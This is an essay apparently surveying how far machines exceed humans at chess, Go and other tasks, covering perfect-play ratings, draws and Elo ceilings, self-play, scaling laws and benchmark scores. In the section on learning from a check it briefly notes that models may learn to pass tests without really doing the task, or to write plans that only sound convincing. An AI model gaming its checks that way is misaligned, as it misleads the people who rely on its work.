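Chess is far from solved. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of positions between 10^40 and 10^50, very roughly the square of the number in draughts. People know perfect play only for endings with few pieces. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post by Kenneth Regan, describes tables of perfect play for all positions with seven or fewer pieces. Some of the wins take over 500 moves, many of which no human or program of the time would have found without the tables.

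For the whole game there are only estimates. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, had the engine Rybka 3 judge the moves of players with known ratings and worked out the average error at each level. Players rated 2200 gave away about 0.088 of a pawn per move, on a scale that shrinks errors made when one side is already well ahead, and players rated 2700 gave away 0.057. A straight line through these figures gives:

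rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error

A player who made no errors would therefore have a rating of 3571. But this estimate extends the line almost 900 points beyond the ratings of the players used to fit it. It also assumes that Rybka's evaluations are perfect, so a player who understood a position better than Rybka would appear to be making mistakes.

Regan also has a simpler argument that doesn't rely on judging moves. Suppose a human rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect player and lost the rest. That is a score of 1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points, so perfect play would be rated about 3600. He applied the same reasoning to engines in *Truth From Zero?* and again in seminar notes (University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025)). In the notes, he argued that if Stockfish 17, with a little randomness in its choice of moves, can score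 at least 25% against any opponent, then no player can be more than about 200 points above it. He concluded that no player could have a rating above the 3800s, and gave 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

The 25% figure is the weak point. Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero?*, objected that a perfect player often has several equally sound moves and could pick the one most likely to make a particular engine err. Regan's randomness is meant to stop an opponent from preparing one winning line in advance, but it wouldn't help an engine that misjudges a whole type of position, as KataGo did in Go. Chess engines may have no comparable flaw, but nobody has proved this.

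Regan also warns that his statistical estimates are unreliable above 3100, because the engine behind them plays at about that level. His estimate of a perfect player's rating ranges from about 3200 to over 5000, depending on which measure he extrapolates to perfect play.

Even the bottom of his "reasonable range" is well above the best humans. Against a perfect player rated 3500, Magnus Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about three points in a hundred games, and against one rated 4000, about one point in six hundred. Humans and engines can also be compared by thinking time, which doesn't require putting them on one rating list. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the time, or about seven seconds if the champion had two hours for the game.

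### Why engine ratings level off

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey writes that after the top chess engines passed humans, their ratings rose more slowly "near an asymptote somewhere over 3,500". This leads him to think that machine intelligence in general will probably hit a limit too, though one well above ours.

The number is out of date. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings from volunteers who test engines. The engine Reckless has 4101 points, the highest rating on their list for Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. Stockfish 18 leads another list, for a different set of starting positions, with 3829. These figures alone don't refute Howey, because the overall level of the ratings on an engine list is arbitrary. It matters more whether engines are still improving.

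Chess programs are still improving, by their developers' measurements. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points on its predecessor, Stockfish 17 up to 46, Stockfish 18 up to 46, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, up to 44. The total gain since version 15 appeared in April 2022 is at most 186 points, or about 42 a year, which is close to the average pace of chess programs since 1957.

Other tests show much less progress. Rebel's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* puts version 18 only 28 points above version 17.1. A hobbyist's list, SCCT (2026), puts it 3 points above version 17, with 73% of its games drawn. The top rating on the volunteers' Chess960 list was already 4090 in December 2025 (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)*, 2025), so it rose by only 11 points in over eight months.

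Much of the disagreement probably comes from draws. In Rebel's test, Stockfish 18 played 27,000 games against nine strong rivals, and 62% were draws. The best engines draw so often from balanced openings that testers learn very little from a game. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known engine tournament, therefore choose openings in which one side already stands about halfway between a draw and a win. The engines play each opening twice, once from each side, so neither benefits overall. If White wins both games, the pair is tied. An engine comes out ahead by winning with the better side and drawing with the worse one.

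In the 2020 final, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish won 18 games and Leela Chess Zero won 9, all of them with White. In eight pairs of games, White won both. Stockfish won ten of the remaining pairs and Leela won one, so 11 of the 50 pairs decided the match. If the openings had been balanced, most of those 11 pairs would probably have been drawn.

Suppose, then, that an engine plays a perfect opponent, draws 90% of the games and loses 10%. It scores 45%. By the Elo formula, that puts perfect play only about 35 points above it. Now let the engine improve:

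| Games lost to the perfect player (the rest drawn) | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| 5% | 47.5% | 17 points |
| 1% | 49.5% | 3 points |

The engine now loses one-tenth as often as before and has gained about 32 rating points. Its rating would appear to plateau, even though it had become much harder to beat. Greater intelligence could add at most another 3 points in these matches, because the best possible result against a perfect player is a draw.

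The size of the gap also depends on how the rating system counts draws. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its score of 64% implies a lead of 100 rating points. (Critics complained that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and a rigid time limit, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.) If only decisive games counted, the same games would give AlphaZero a score of 100%, and the formula would put no limit on its lead.

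In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, says ratings have a ceiling because he believes that chess is a draw and that a player rated around 4000 could steer any game to one. The figure of 4000 is his guess, but the limit he describes is a property of chess. Howey may be right that chess ratings are approaching a ceiling, but this doesn't imply that machine intelligence is approaching one, since ratings would plateau in any game where strong players can nearly always avoid losing.

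### The distance in Go

The gap between humans and machines looks much larger in Go than in chess. *Truth From Zero?* puts AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version from October 2017, at 5185 on the Go rating scale, over 1,500 points above the best humans, while AlphaZero was less than 700 points ahead in chess. A 1,500-point lead predicts odds of more than 5,000 to 1 in favor of the stronger player. AlphaZero's lead in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, was also over 1,500 points.

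Regan attributes the difference to draws. A chess player who falls slightly behind can often still draw, because a small advantage may not be enough to force checkmate. In Go, White usually receives a fractional number of points for moving second, so somebody has to win, and a lead of half a point is enough. Slightly better play therefore wins far more games in Go than in chess. The ratings don't show that humans understand Go less well than chess.

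Handicap stones give a more concrete measure. Since Shin Jinseo needed two of them to beat KataGo, the best human player is at least about two stones short of perfect play. Professionals have traditionally guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player, which would put today's programs only a stone or two from perfect play. But that guess wasn't based on games against a perfect player. Programs can also fail to detect the capture of a huge ring of stones, so they may be further from perfect play than their results against humans suggest.

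Headroom thus ranges from none in tic-tac-toe to very little in draughts as Tinsley played it and a great deal in Go. It can't be inferred from how far a champion outplays other people. Tinsley was almost unbeatable and close to perfect, while the best Go professionals also beat nearly everyone but turned out to be at least two stones weaker than perfect play. Extending the argument from chess and Go to another task requires measuring the headroom there, usually without a solved version for comparison.

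## How machine skill grows, and how it gets past its human teachers

To use the room above human level, a machine must keep improving after it reaches that level. Game programs get their strength from search (working through possible moves and replies) and judgement (estimating how good a position is without playing it out). Deep Blue relied heavily on search and could examine 200 million positions a second.

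Searching further ahead quickly takes much more computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million, so two more turns take a hundred times as much work. Better judgement lets a program skip moves that look bad, but judging each position more carefully also takes computing power.

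### How self-play works

In self-play, a program uses search to improve its own judgement. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero did this. It started with a neural network set to random values and no examples of human play, then repeated four steps:

1. The network takes a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
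2. A search explores the likelier moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and concentrates on the moves that hold up best.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those the search explored most. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

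The search has to divide its time between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. In the chess program that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, built on the same principle, the search always follows the move with the highest value of:

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, and P is the probability the network first gave it. N is how often the search has visited the current position, and n is how often it has tried this move from there. The network may at first give the highest probability to a move that wins a pawn. If the search then finds a dangerous reply, Q falls and the search shifts to safer moves. Training then makes the network less likely to rank such a move first, so the next search starts from a better guess.

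After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It used four of Google's specialised chips and its opponent used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5185 with search. Without search, when it played its first choice, it was rated 3055, close to the 3144 of the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion.

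The method also works in other games. According to Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, AlphaZero used it to master chess, shogi and Go, and beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game chess match, winning 155 games and losing six. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 specialised chips. Braun trained a chess program from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The program reached a rating of about 3250 on a scale based on an older version of Stockfish.

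### What a lead costs

Grace estimates that chess engines gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. At 60 points per doubling, the engine's 676-point lead over Magnus Carlsen at his peak would take about 11 doublings, or roughly 2,500 times the hardware. Halving the gain to 30 points raises this to about 23 doublings, or 6 million times the hardware.

For comparison, Grace very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 points of chess skill. Brain size has a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) of about 10%, so a doubling is around seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one-third, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to about two of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, and one standard deviation of chess skill is 300 points,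 the gain is 2 × ½ × 300 = 300.

Almost every step in this calculation is weak. Nobody has a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, so the calculation applies a pattern found among ordinary people to a brain far larger than any of theirs. The correlation doesn't show that extra brain tissue causes extra intelligence, since good childhood nutrition, for example, might increase both. The 300 points come from a book, *Genius in Chess*, that didn't justify the figure, and the assumption about half the variation happens to reproduce it. The estimate implies that a brain about five times as large would be enough for a 676-point lead, but it is too shaky to show that brains gain more from size than chess engines do.

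Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. In Go, a tenfold increase went with a gain of 246 points. Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

The historical figure may be higher than Grace's because software improved over the same period, and a comparison of old and new programs can count software gains as hardware gains. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. In many fields covered by an AI Impacts summary, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Silver and colleagues found that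 one change to the design of AlphaGo's network added over 600 points and another added about 600 more. At 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, either change improved play about as much as 275 times the computing power would. A 676-point lead therefore doesn't have to come from hardware alone.

### Scaling experiments

Experiments can separate the effects of computing power and better software by training many programs with the same method and varying only the scale. Jones did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured them against a program that plays perfectly at those sizes. On every board, the best networks did little better than random play until training reached a certain scale. They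 then gained about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in training, and levelled off at perfect play.

A program with twice its opponent's training won roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that if one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins, the first player also wins two times in three. Perhaps training gives a program a stock of strategies in proportion to its computing power, and the player with the better strategy wins. But Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

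Each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, that training took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued to a 19×19 board, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years, though this extrapolates far beyond the seven small boards that the pattern comes from.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar law in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. The odds of winning rose with the ratio of the two programs' training compute, raised to the power 0.55:

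odds = (compute of player / compute of opponent)^0.55

A program with twice its opponent's compute has odds of about 1.46 to 1, which means it scores about 59% of the points. This law held until the programs were close to perfect play.

Games without an opponent can follow the same pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. To get Elo ratings for single-player games, they had every pair of programs play the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The ratings rose steadily with training compute, and small experiments predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger. The programs' average scores were much harder to predict.

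| Programs | Elo points per tenfold increase | Elo points per doubling | Increase needed for 676 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines, hardware (Grace) | 100–200 | 30–60 | 2,500 to 6 million times |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 73 | 620 times |
| Go programs (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 74 | 560 times |
| Hex, training (Jones) | 500 | 150 | 22 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 66 | 1,200 times |
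| Starpilot, training (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 73 | 640 times |
| Craftax, training (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 67 | 1,000 times |

Most of these figures are surprisingly close, but a point in Hex doesn't represent the same amount of skill as a point in chess. Computing power used for training is also a different resource from computing power used during a game, though each can partly replace the other. In Hex, a program given ten times as much training played equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

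The law also has exceptions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that networks for draughts and for Oware, an African game of moving seeds between pits, improved with size up to a point and then got worse. They hadn't reached the limit of perfect play, because Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so those endings appear very often in the training data. The larger networks got better at judging them and worse at judging the early positions that matter more. Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size in Craftax didn't always grow with the training budget, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

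Extra search also helps less as a chess program improves. Braun's program gained 469 rating points when it went from 100 searches per move to 1,000, then 189 from the next tenfold increase and 137 from the one after. Part of this slowdown comes from draws, which narrow the rating gaps between strong players. Draws made up 18% of the games at 100 searches per move and 56% at 100,000.

### No limit, but at a rising price

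Even where the gain per doubling stays constant, people can describe the same law as unlimited growth or as diminishing returns. An engine that starts on one computer and gains 60 points per doubling needs one extra computer for its first 60 points, two more for the next 60 and four more for the 60 after that. Each step takes twice as many extra computers as the one before, reaching 512 for the tenth, but every doubling still adds 60 points, at least until play is nearly perfect.

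Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain how two measures of the same skill can behave so differently. They compare playing strength to lottery tickets. A player with three tickets for each one its opponent holds should score 75%. There is no limit to how many tickets a player can collect, but nobody can score more than 100%. Under the law for Connect Four, a program that trains with more compute than a fixed opponent should do as follows:

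| Compute compared with the opponent's | Elo lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 220 | 78% |
| 100 times | 440 | 93% |
| 1,000 times | 660 | 98% |
| 10,000 times | 880 | 99.4% |

Each row adds 220 points, but the first tenfold increase raises the score by 28 percentage points and the fourth by less than two.

A straight-line rise in Elo ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chess programs gained 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and at that rate their odds against an opponent who never improved would have grown tenfold about every nine years. The post from Princeton CITP nevertheless gives chess as its example of diminishing returns, because ratings rose in a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and software improved exponentially.

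The choice of measure matters outside games too. If an AI system makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a long task, and any mistake ruins the result, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it has an even chance of getting through 693. Its accuracy on each step has risen by less than one percentage point, but it can manage tasks ten times as long. However, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

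Progress doesn't have to slow when each gain in skill takes more compute, as long as compute grows quickly enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI, which combines the effects of better chips, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, the 11 to 23 doublings needed for a 676-point lead would take between three and a half and seven years. They don't claim to know whether AI capabilities in general will rise in a straight line or exponentially as compute grows. Growth this fast will eventually run into physical and economic limits.

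### Can a program beat the people it imitates?

AlphaGo Zero got past human players by playing against itself, but language models begin by imitating people. They learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. A model that learns only to write what a person would write may seem unable to do better than its best teacher.

To test this with chess, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next character in the written records of online games. The models were never shown a board or the rules, and each was trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at close to 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 didn't play above that level.

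The first two models beat their teachers by averaging away mistakes, in effect taking a majority vote. Imagine a position where each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of several bad moves at random. A model that plays each move as often as the players do also finds the best move 60% of the time. But a model that always picks the players' most common move finds the best one every time, because no single bad move is as common.

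Zhang and colleagues controlled this with a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more strongly a model favours its most likely choice. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that plays each move as often as its teachers do can't outperform the best of them. In the experiments, the models beat their teachers only at low temperatures. The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions, where the vote avoided a serious mistake that a typical weak player might make.

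A majority vote can also combine different strengths. If some players understand openings, others understand endings, and each group chooses more or less at random in the phase it doesn't understand, the most common move will be good in both phases. A model could then outplay each of its teachers with only the knowledge they had between them. This may help explain how a language model that has learned from specialists in hundreds of fields can know more than any one of them.

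But voting doesn't help with mistakes that most people share. If 60% of players prefer the same bad move, the model will play it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is roughly what stopped the third model. Random errors may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. They also found less variety in the stronger group's moves. They write that their results show "just denoising of errors" and no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. This fits Timothy B. Lee's expectation that AI systems will slow down when they run out of human knowledge to learn, though that may happen somewhat above the level of the best individual.

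Silver and colleagues directly compared imitation with self-play. They trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. At first it played better than the self-taught program, and it remained better at predicting human moves. But the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the self-play method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The imitator could only get closer to a fixed set of human games, whereas the self-taught program's training examples improved as its play did.

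### Learning from a check

Language models can get past human examples in a similar way on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts, and a checker marks each one. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and those that failed less likely. This is reinforcement learning, as in AlphaGo Zero, but with the checker in place of the rules that decide who won.

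Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so the training doesn't depend on how well people can solve it. A program that no human programmer would have thought of can still pass a test suite. But someone still has to write tests that catch wrong answers, or the model may learn to pass the tests without doing the task properly.

Self-play has an advantage over this kind of training because a program that plays itself always has an opponent of equal strength, so in a game like Go one side wins and there is something to learn. A language model learns nothing from the checker about how to solve a hard problem if it fails every attempt, and it has nothing to improve if it succeeds every time. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and researchers have tried to adapt self-play to provide them. *Absolute Zero* (2025), cited in *Scaling Self-Play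 with Self-Guidance* (2026), aims to train reasoning without any outside data. Genewein and colleagues think that data from AI systems' own activity may allow progress to continue fairly smoothly when high-quality human data runs out.

It is less clear how far skill from checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Most of the recent achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are checkable. Besides results in mathematics, they include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A computer can test whether a translated program runs and whether an attack works. One exception is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, because its proposals still need laboratory testing. The list is only weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over, because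 they chose it to illustrate what cheaper AI would make widely available, and success is easier to demonstrate when a computer can confirm it.

Where no automatic check exists, developers can train a model on people's judgements of its work, or on the output of another model that predicts those judgements. Human performance needn't be the limit then either, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. A reader who can't write a good detective story can still say which of two is better, and enough of these choices could train a model to write better stories than that reader could. But the training can't reward a quality that the judge doesn't notice. If the judge can tell whether a ten-year business plan sounds convincing but not whether it would work, the model will learn to write plans that sound convincing.

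## Which tasks resemble chess and Go

Premise 3 says that most cognitive tasks are like chess and Go in the respects that let machines pass the best humans. At least five properties of the games helped machines to do it:

1. **Fixed rules.** A bishop moves the same way in every game.
2. **A clear result.** Nobody has to judge who won.
3. **Cheap, fast practice.** AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days.
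4. **All the information in view.** Both players see the whole board.
5. **Opponents limited mainly by computation.** A grandmaster knows the rules perfectly but can't work through thousands of lines of play.

Few jobs have all five properties. A trial lawyer doesn't know everything the other side has found, may wait two years for a verdict, and can't run the same trial again with a different argument. If machines needed all five, premise 3 would be plainly false.

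### What machines can do without

Machines can also play well at games that involve luck or hidden information. In backgammon, the dice often let the worse player win, yet in the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, came close to the best human players after about 1.5 million games against itself. In poker, where players can't see each other's cards, the program Cepheus plays the version with fixed bet sizes nearly perfectly. In 2017 another program, Libratus, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the version without a betting limit.

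StarCraft II is much messier than chess or Go. Players command armies in real time, see only the parts of the map near their own units, and choose from an enormous number of possible actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then played against a league of other versions of itself. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of players on the official ladder, though top professionals could still beat it. AlphaStar could still get plenty of practice, since each copy of an early version played up to 200 years of games in two weeks.

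General AI models have also become good at some games without training designed for each one. *Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game with a lot of luck. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it took the best models six months to go from struggling at the game to winning over 90% of runs. This was at the game's base difficulty, so it doesn't show that they have passed the best humans.

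Fixed rules matter mainly because a program that knows the rules can generate its own practice games. A program that isn't told the rules can still manage if it can experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing.

Slow, expensive practice delays machines more than it stops them, but the delay can be very long. A company that ran 100 clinical trials at a time, each lasting three years, would need 147,000 years to run 4.9 million of them. To avoid such a delay, machines would have to learn far more from each trial than AlphaGo Zero learned from each game. This is possible, since people learn from a few trials, but self-play in Go is no evidence that it will be easy.

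The second property, a clear result, is the most important one for machines. Training them requires a signal that separates better work from worse, even above the human level. The signal can be unreliable if its errors are random, because random errors average out, as luck with the dice does over a million games of backgammon. A biased signal is much worse, because more practice reinforces the bias.

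The fifth property is that even the best humans have room to improve. The argument doesn't depend on why they fall short, but the reason affects what a machine needs in order to do better. Faster computers help when people can't calculate enough, but when nobody has the relevant facts, someone has to find them.

### Narayanan's three limits

The case against premise 3 depends largely on this last point. Narayanan gives writing as an example of a task with an intrinsic limit, and medical research as an example of one limited by knowledge. The limit in chess is computational, so if most tasks are more like writing or medical research, we can learn little about them from computers beating people at chess.

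He and Kapoor explain their reasoning in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They think there are few real tasks where human limitations are "so telling" that AI can far surpass people as it did in chess, where a vast amount of computation gives it a decisive advantage in speed. In other tasks, they argue, a trained team with simple tools can already do nearly all the calculation that helps. They expect this to be true of forecasting elections. They also predict that AI will gain no meaningful lead in persuading people to act against their own interests.

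They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly, because people and institutions take time to put a technology to use. They don't say that AI will stop improving, so evidence that a model has become more capable doesn't refute their wider view, though it could refute their claims about particular tasks.

Scott Alexander objects that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought human ability close to the maximum. Nothing on the African savanna rewarded people for making the most accurate possible forecasts, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if their brains were nearly ideal for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that by human ability they mean what people can do with training, data and tools, which may include AI, rather than what an unaided brain can do.

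This answers the point about evolution but makes the comparison between humans and machines unclear. Someone who copies Stockfish's moves plays exactly as well as Stockfish, so if that counts as human ability, machines have never passed humans at chess. A more informative test is whether the person still adds anything to the machine's play, and in chess people had stopped doing so by about 2014. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions partly avoid this problem because their human teams need only "simple automated tools".

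It's also hard to put a task in just one of the three categories. Go professionals got better after 2016 by studying the moves of programs. Their brains were no faster than before, so part of what had held them back was a lack of knowledge, even though chess and Go are supposed to be the clear cases of a computational limit. Machines used computing power to produce that knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that a limit of knowledge always protects people from being overtaken. However, a program can find good Go moves entirely on a computer, and a medical researcher usually can't test a drug that way.

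### Are more tasks coming to look like chess?

Confident claims about what machines can't do have a poor record, including in chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet a group of AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and beating them all. But in 1996 Levy predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won that match by four points to two and lost the rematch a year later.

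After Deep Blue's victory, many people decided that chess required only brute force and that Go would be a better test of intelligence. Kasparov promoted teams of humans and machines, which for a while seemed to play better than machines alone. These responses were reasonable at the time but had failed within 20 years.

The parallel is a good reason not to infer a permanent limit from a machine's current weakness. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines have won at chess, and they give a reason why other tasks differ. Refuting it requires a task where people were limited by something other than too little calculation and machines surpassed them anyway. Predicting a protein's shape may be one. On the hardest cases, accuracy on a standard measure stayed at around 40% for years until DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 90% in 2020. Most of the older predictions also came from computer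 programs, so faster calculation was not enough. But AlphaFold depended on a large public collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, which fits the idea that a limit caused by missing knowledge can be overcome only when someone gathers the facts.

Newman (2025), who co-founded the startup that became Google Docs, argues in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that the boundary is moving. His starting point is that the human brain is poorly suited to some of the tasks people do. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Even in chess, which suits the brain much better, people can't examine enough lines of play.

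In Newman's view, the exams and puzzles that AI systems had recently mastered were like chess in this way. The systems succeeded through speed, by working through thousands of steps of reasoning, and scale, by memorising vast numbers of facts and patterns. Their judgement wasn't clearly better than people's. A task starts to resemble chess when engineers find a way to apply these strengths of speed and scale to it.

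Newman's examples are from February 2025, and models' progress since then fits the trend he described. He wrote that the best models could answer about a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 74.2% with tools. He chose the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 as an exception because he could usually see the main idea in five to ten seconds, while OpenAI had spent about $2,900 per puzzle to get a good score. Models now score almost 100% on that test's third edition.

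He was unsure how far this would go. Perhaps language models brought a single leap in judgement, which developers have since applied more widely. In that case, tasks such as raising a child or planning a company's strategy might not resemble chess until there is another breakthrough. If judgement is improving as well, they could come to resemble chess without one. Newman sees no evidence that people are close to a fundamental limit at running a research programme or finding the principle behind a set of data. He admits that such a limit is conceivable. Nobody has measured the headroom in these tasks, and a lack of evidence for a limit is weaker than such a measurement would be.

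### Software, diagnosis and essays

**Software engineering** looks like the task most likely to resemble chess. A computer can run a program thousands of times and check the output, and no engineer can hold a million lines of code in mind. But much of the work on a new product is finding out what customers want, and a program can pass every test and still be hard to change a year later. So both computation and knowledge limit how well the job can be done.

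Progress has been fast, but slower in software engineering than in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models using an index that combines many tests into one score. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could meet this definition while some engineers were still better at parts of the job, because the company would only have to value the AI's work more than that of all its human software engineers combined.

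**Medical diagnosis** shows why the number of people in a job is a poor guide to whether machines can do its tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years machines would be better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect magazine reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. According to Narayanan, this doesn't seem to be due to any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, machines could become better than radiologists at reading scans, in line with premise 3, without replacing them.

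How far a machine can surpass doctors at diagnosis depends on its training examples. If they are scans labelled with doctors' opinions, the machine can average away the doctors' random errors, as the chess models trained on weak players did, but it will learn any mistake that most of them share. If the examples include what a biopsy or a later operation found, it can learn signs that no doctor had noticed. Hospitals have archives of such cases, so the machine doesn't need to practise on patients. But if a disease leaves no trace on the scan, even a better reader of scans will miss it, and someone has to order another test. Doctors also still seem to be useful partners, since mixed groups of doctors and AI systems beat AI systems alone in the study of 40,000 diagnoses.

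**Essay writing** is Narayanan's example of a task with an intrinsic limit, but it's unclear what that limit would be. An exam essay has a marking scheme, so full marks are the best possible score, and a machine can practise until it gets them. A magazine essay is judged only by its readers, who may disagree so much that a better writer can't win by a large margin. Suppose readers choose the better of two essays for its quality 60% of the time, and otherwise follow personal tastes that favour each essay equally often. The better essay then wins 80% of the comparisons, however good it is, so its Elo lead can never exceed about 241 points.

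Disagreement among readers can keep a measured lead in writing small, as draws do in chess ratings, so a small lead wouldn't prove that the best authors are close to the best possible essay. It might still mean that readers gain little from anything better, which is a ceiling on benefit. People write mostly for many readers at once. If machines could tailor an essay to each reader's tastes, disagreement among readers would no longer keep their lead over human authors small.

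### Where general AI stands

The argument from chess and Go is about the best humans, but most AI tests don't include a contest against them. The scores below are among the best for each kind of task in autumn 2026. They come from OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests professional tasks in 55 branches of industry.

| Kind of task | Test | Score | Model |
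|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Very hard mathematics problems | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Using a computer's programs | OSWorld 2.1 (part of the test) | 89.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Scientific research on a computer | Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Expert questions in many fields | Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
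| Software engineering | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Business processes | AutomationBench | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Professional tasks with checkable results | Agents' Last Exam | 45.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Paid freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

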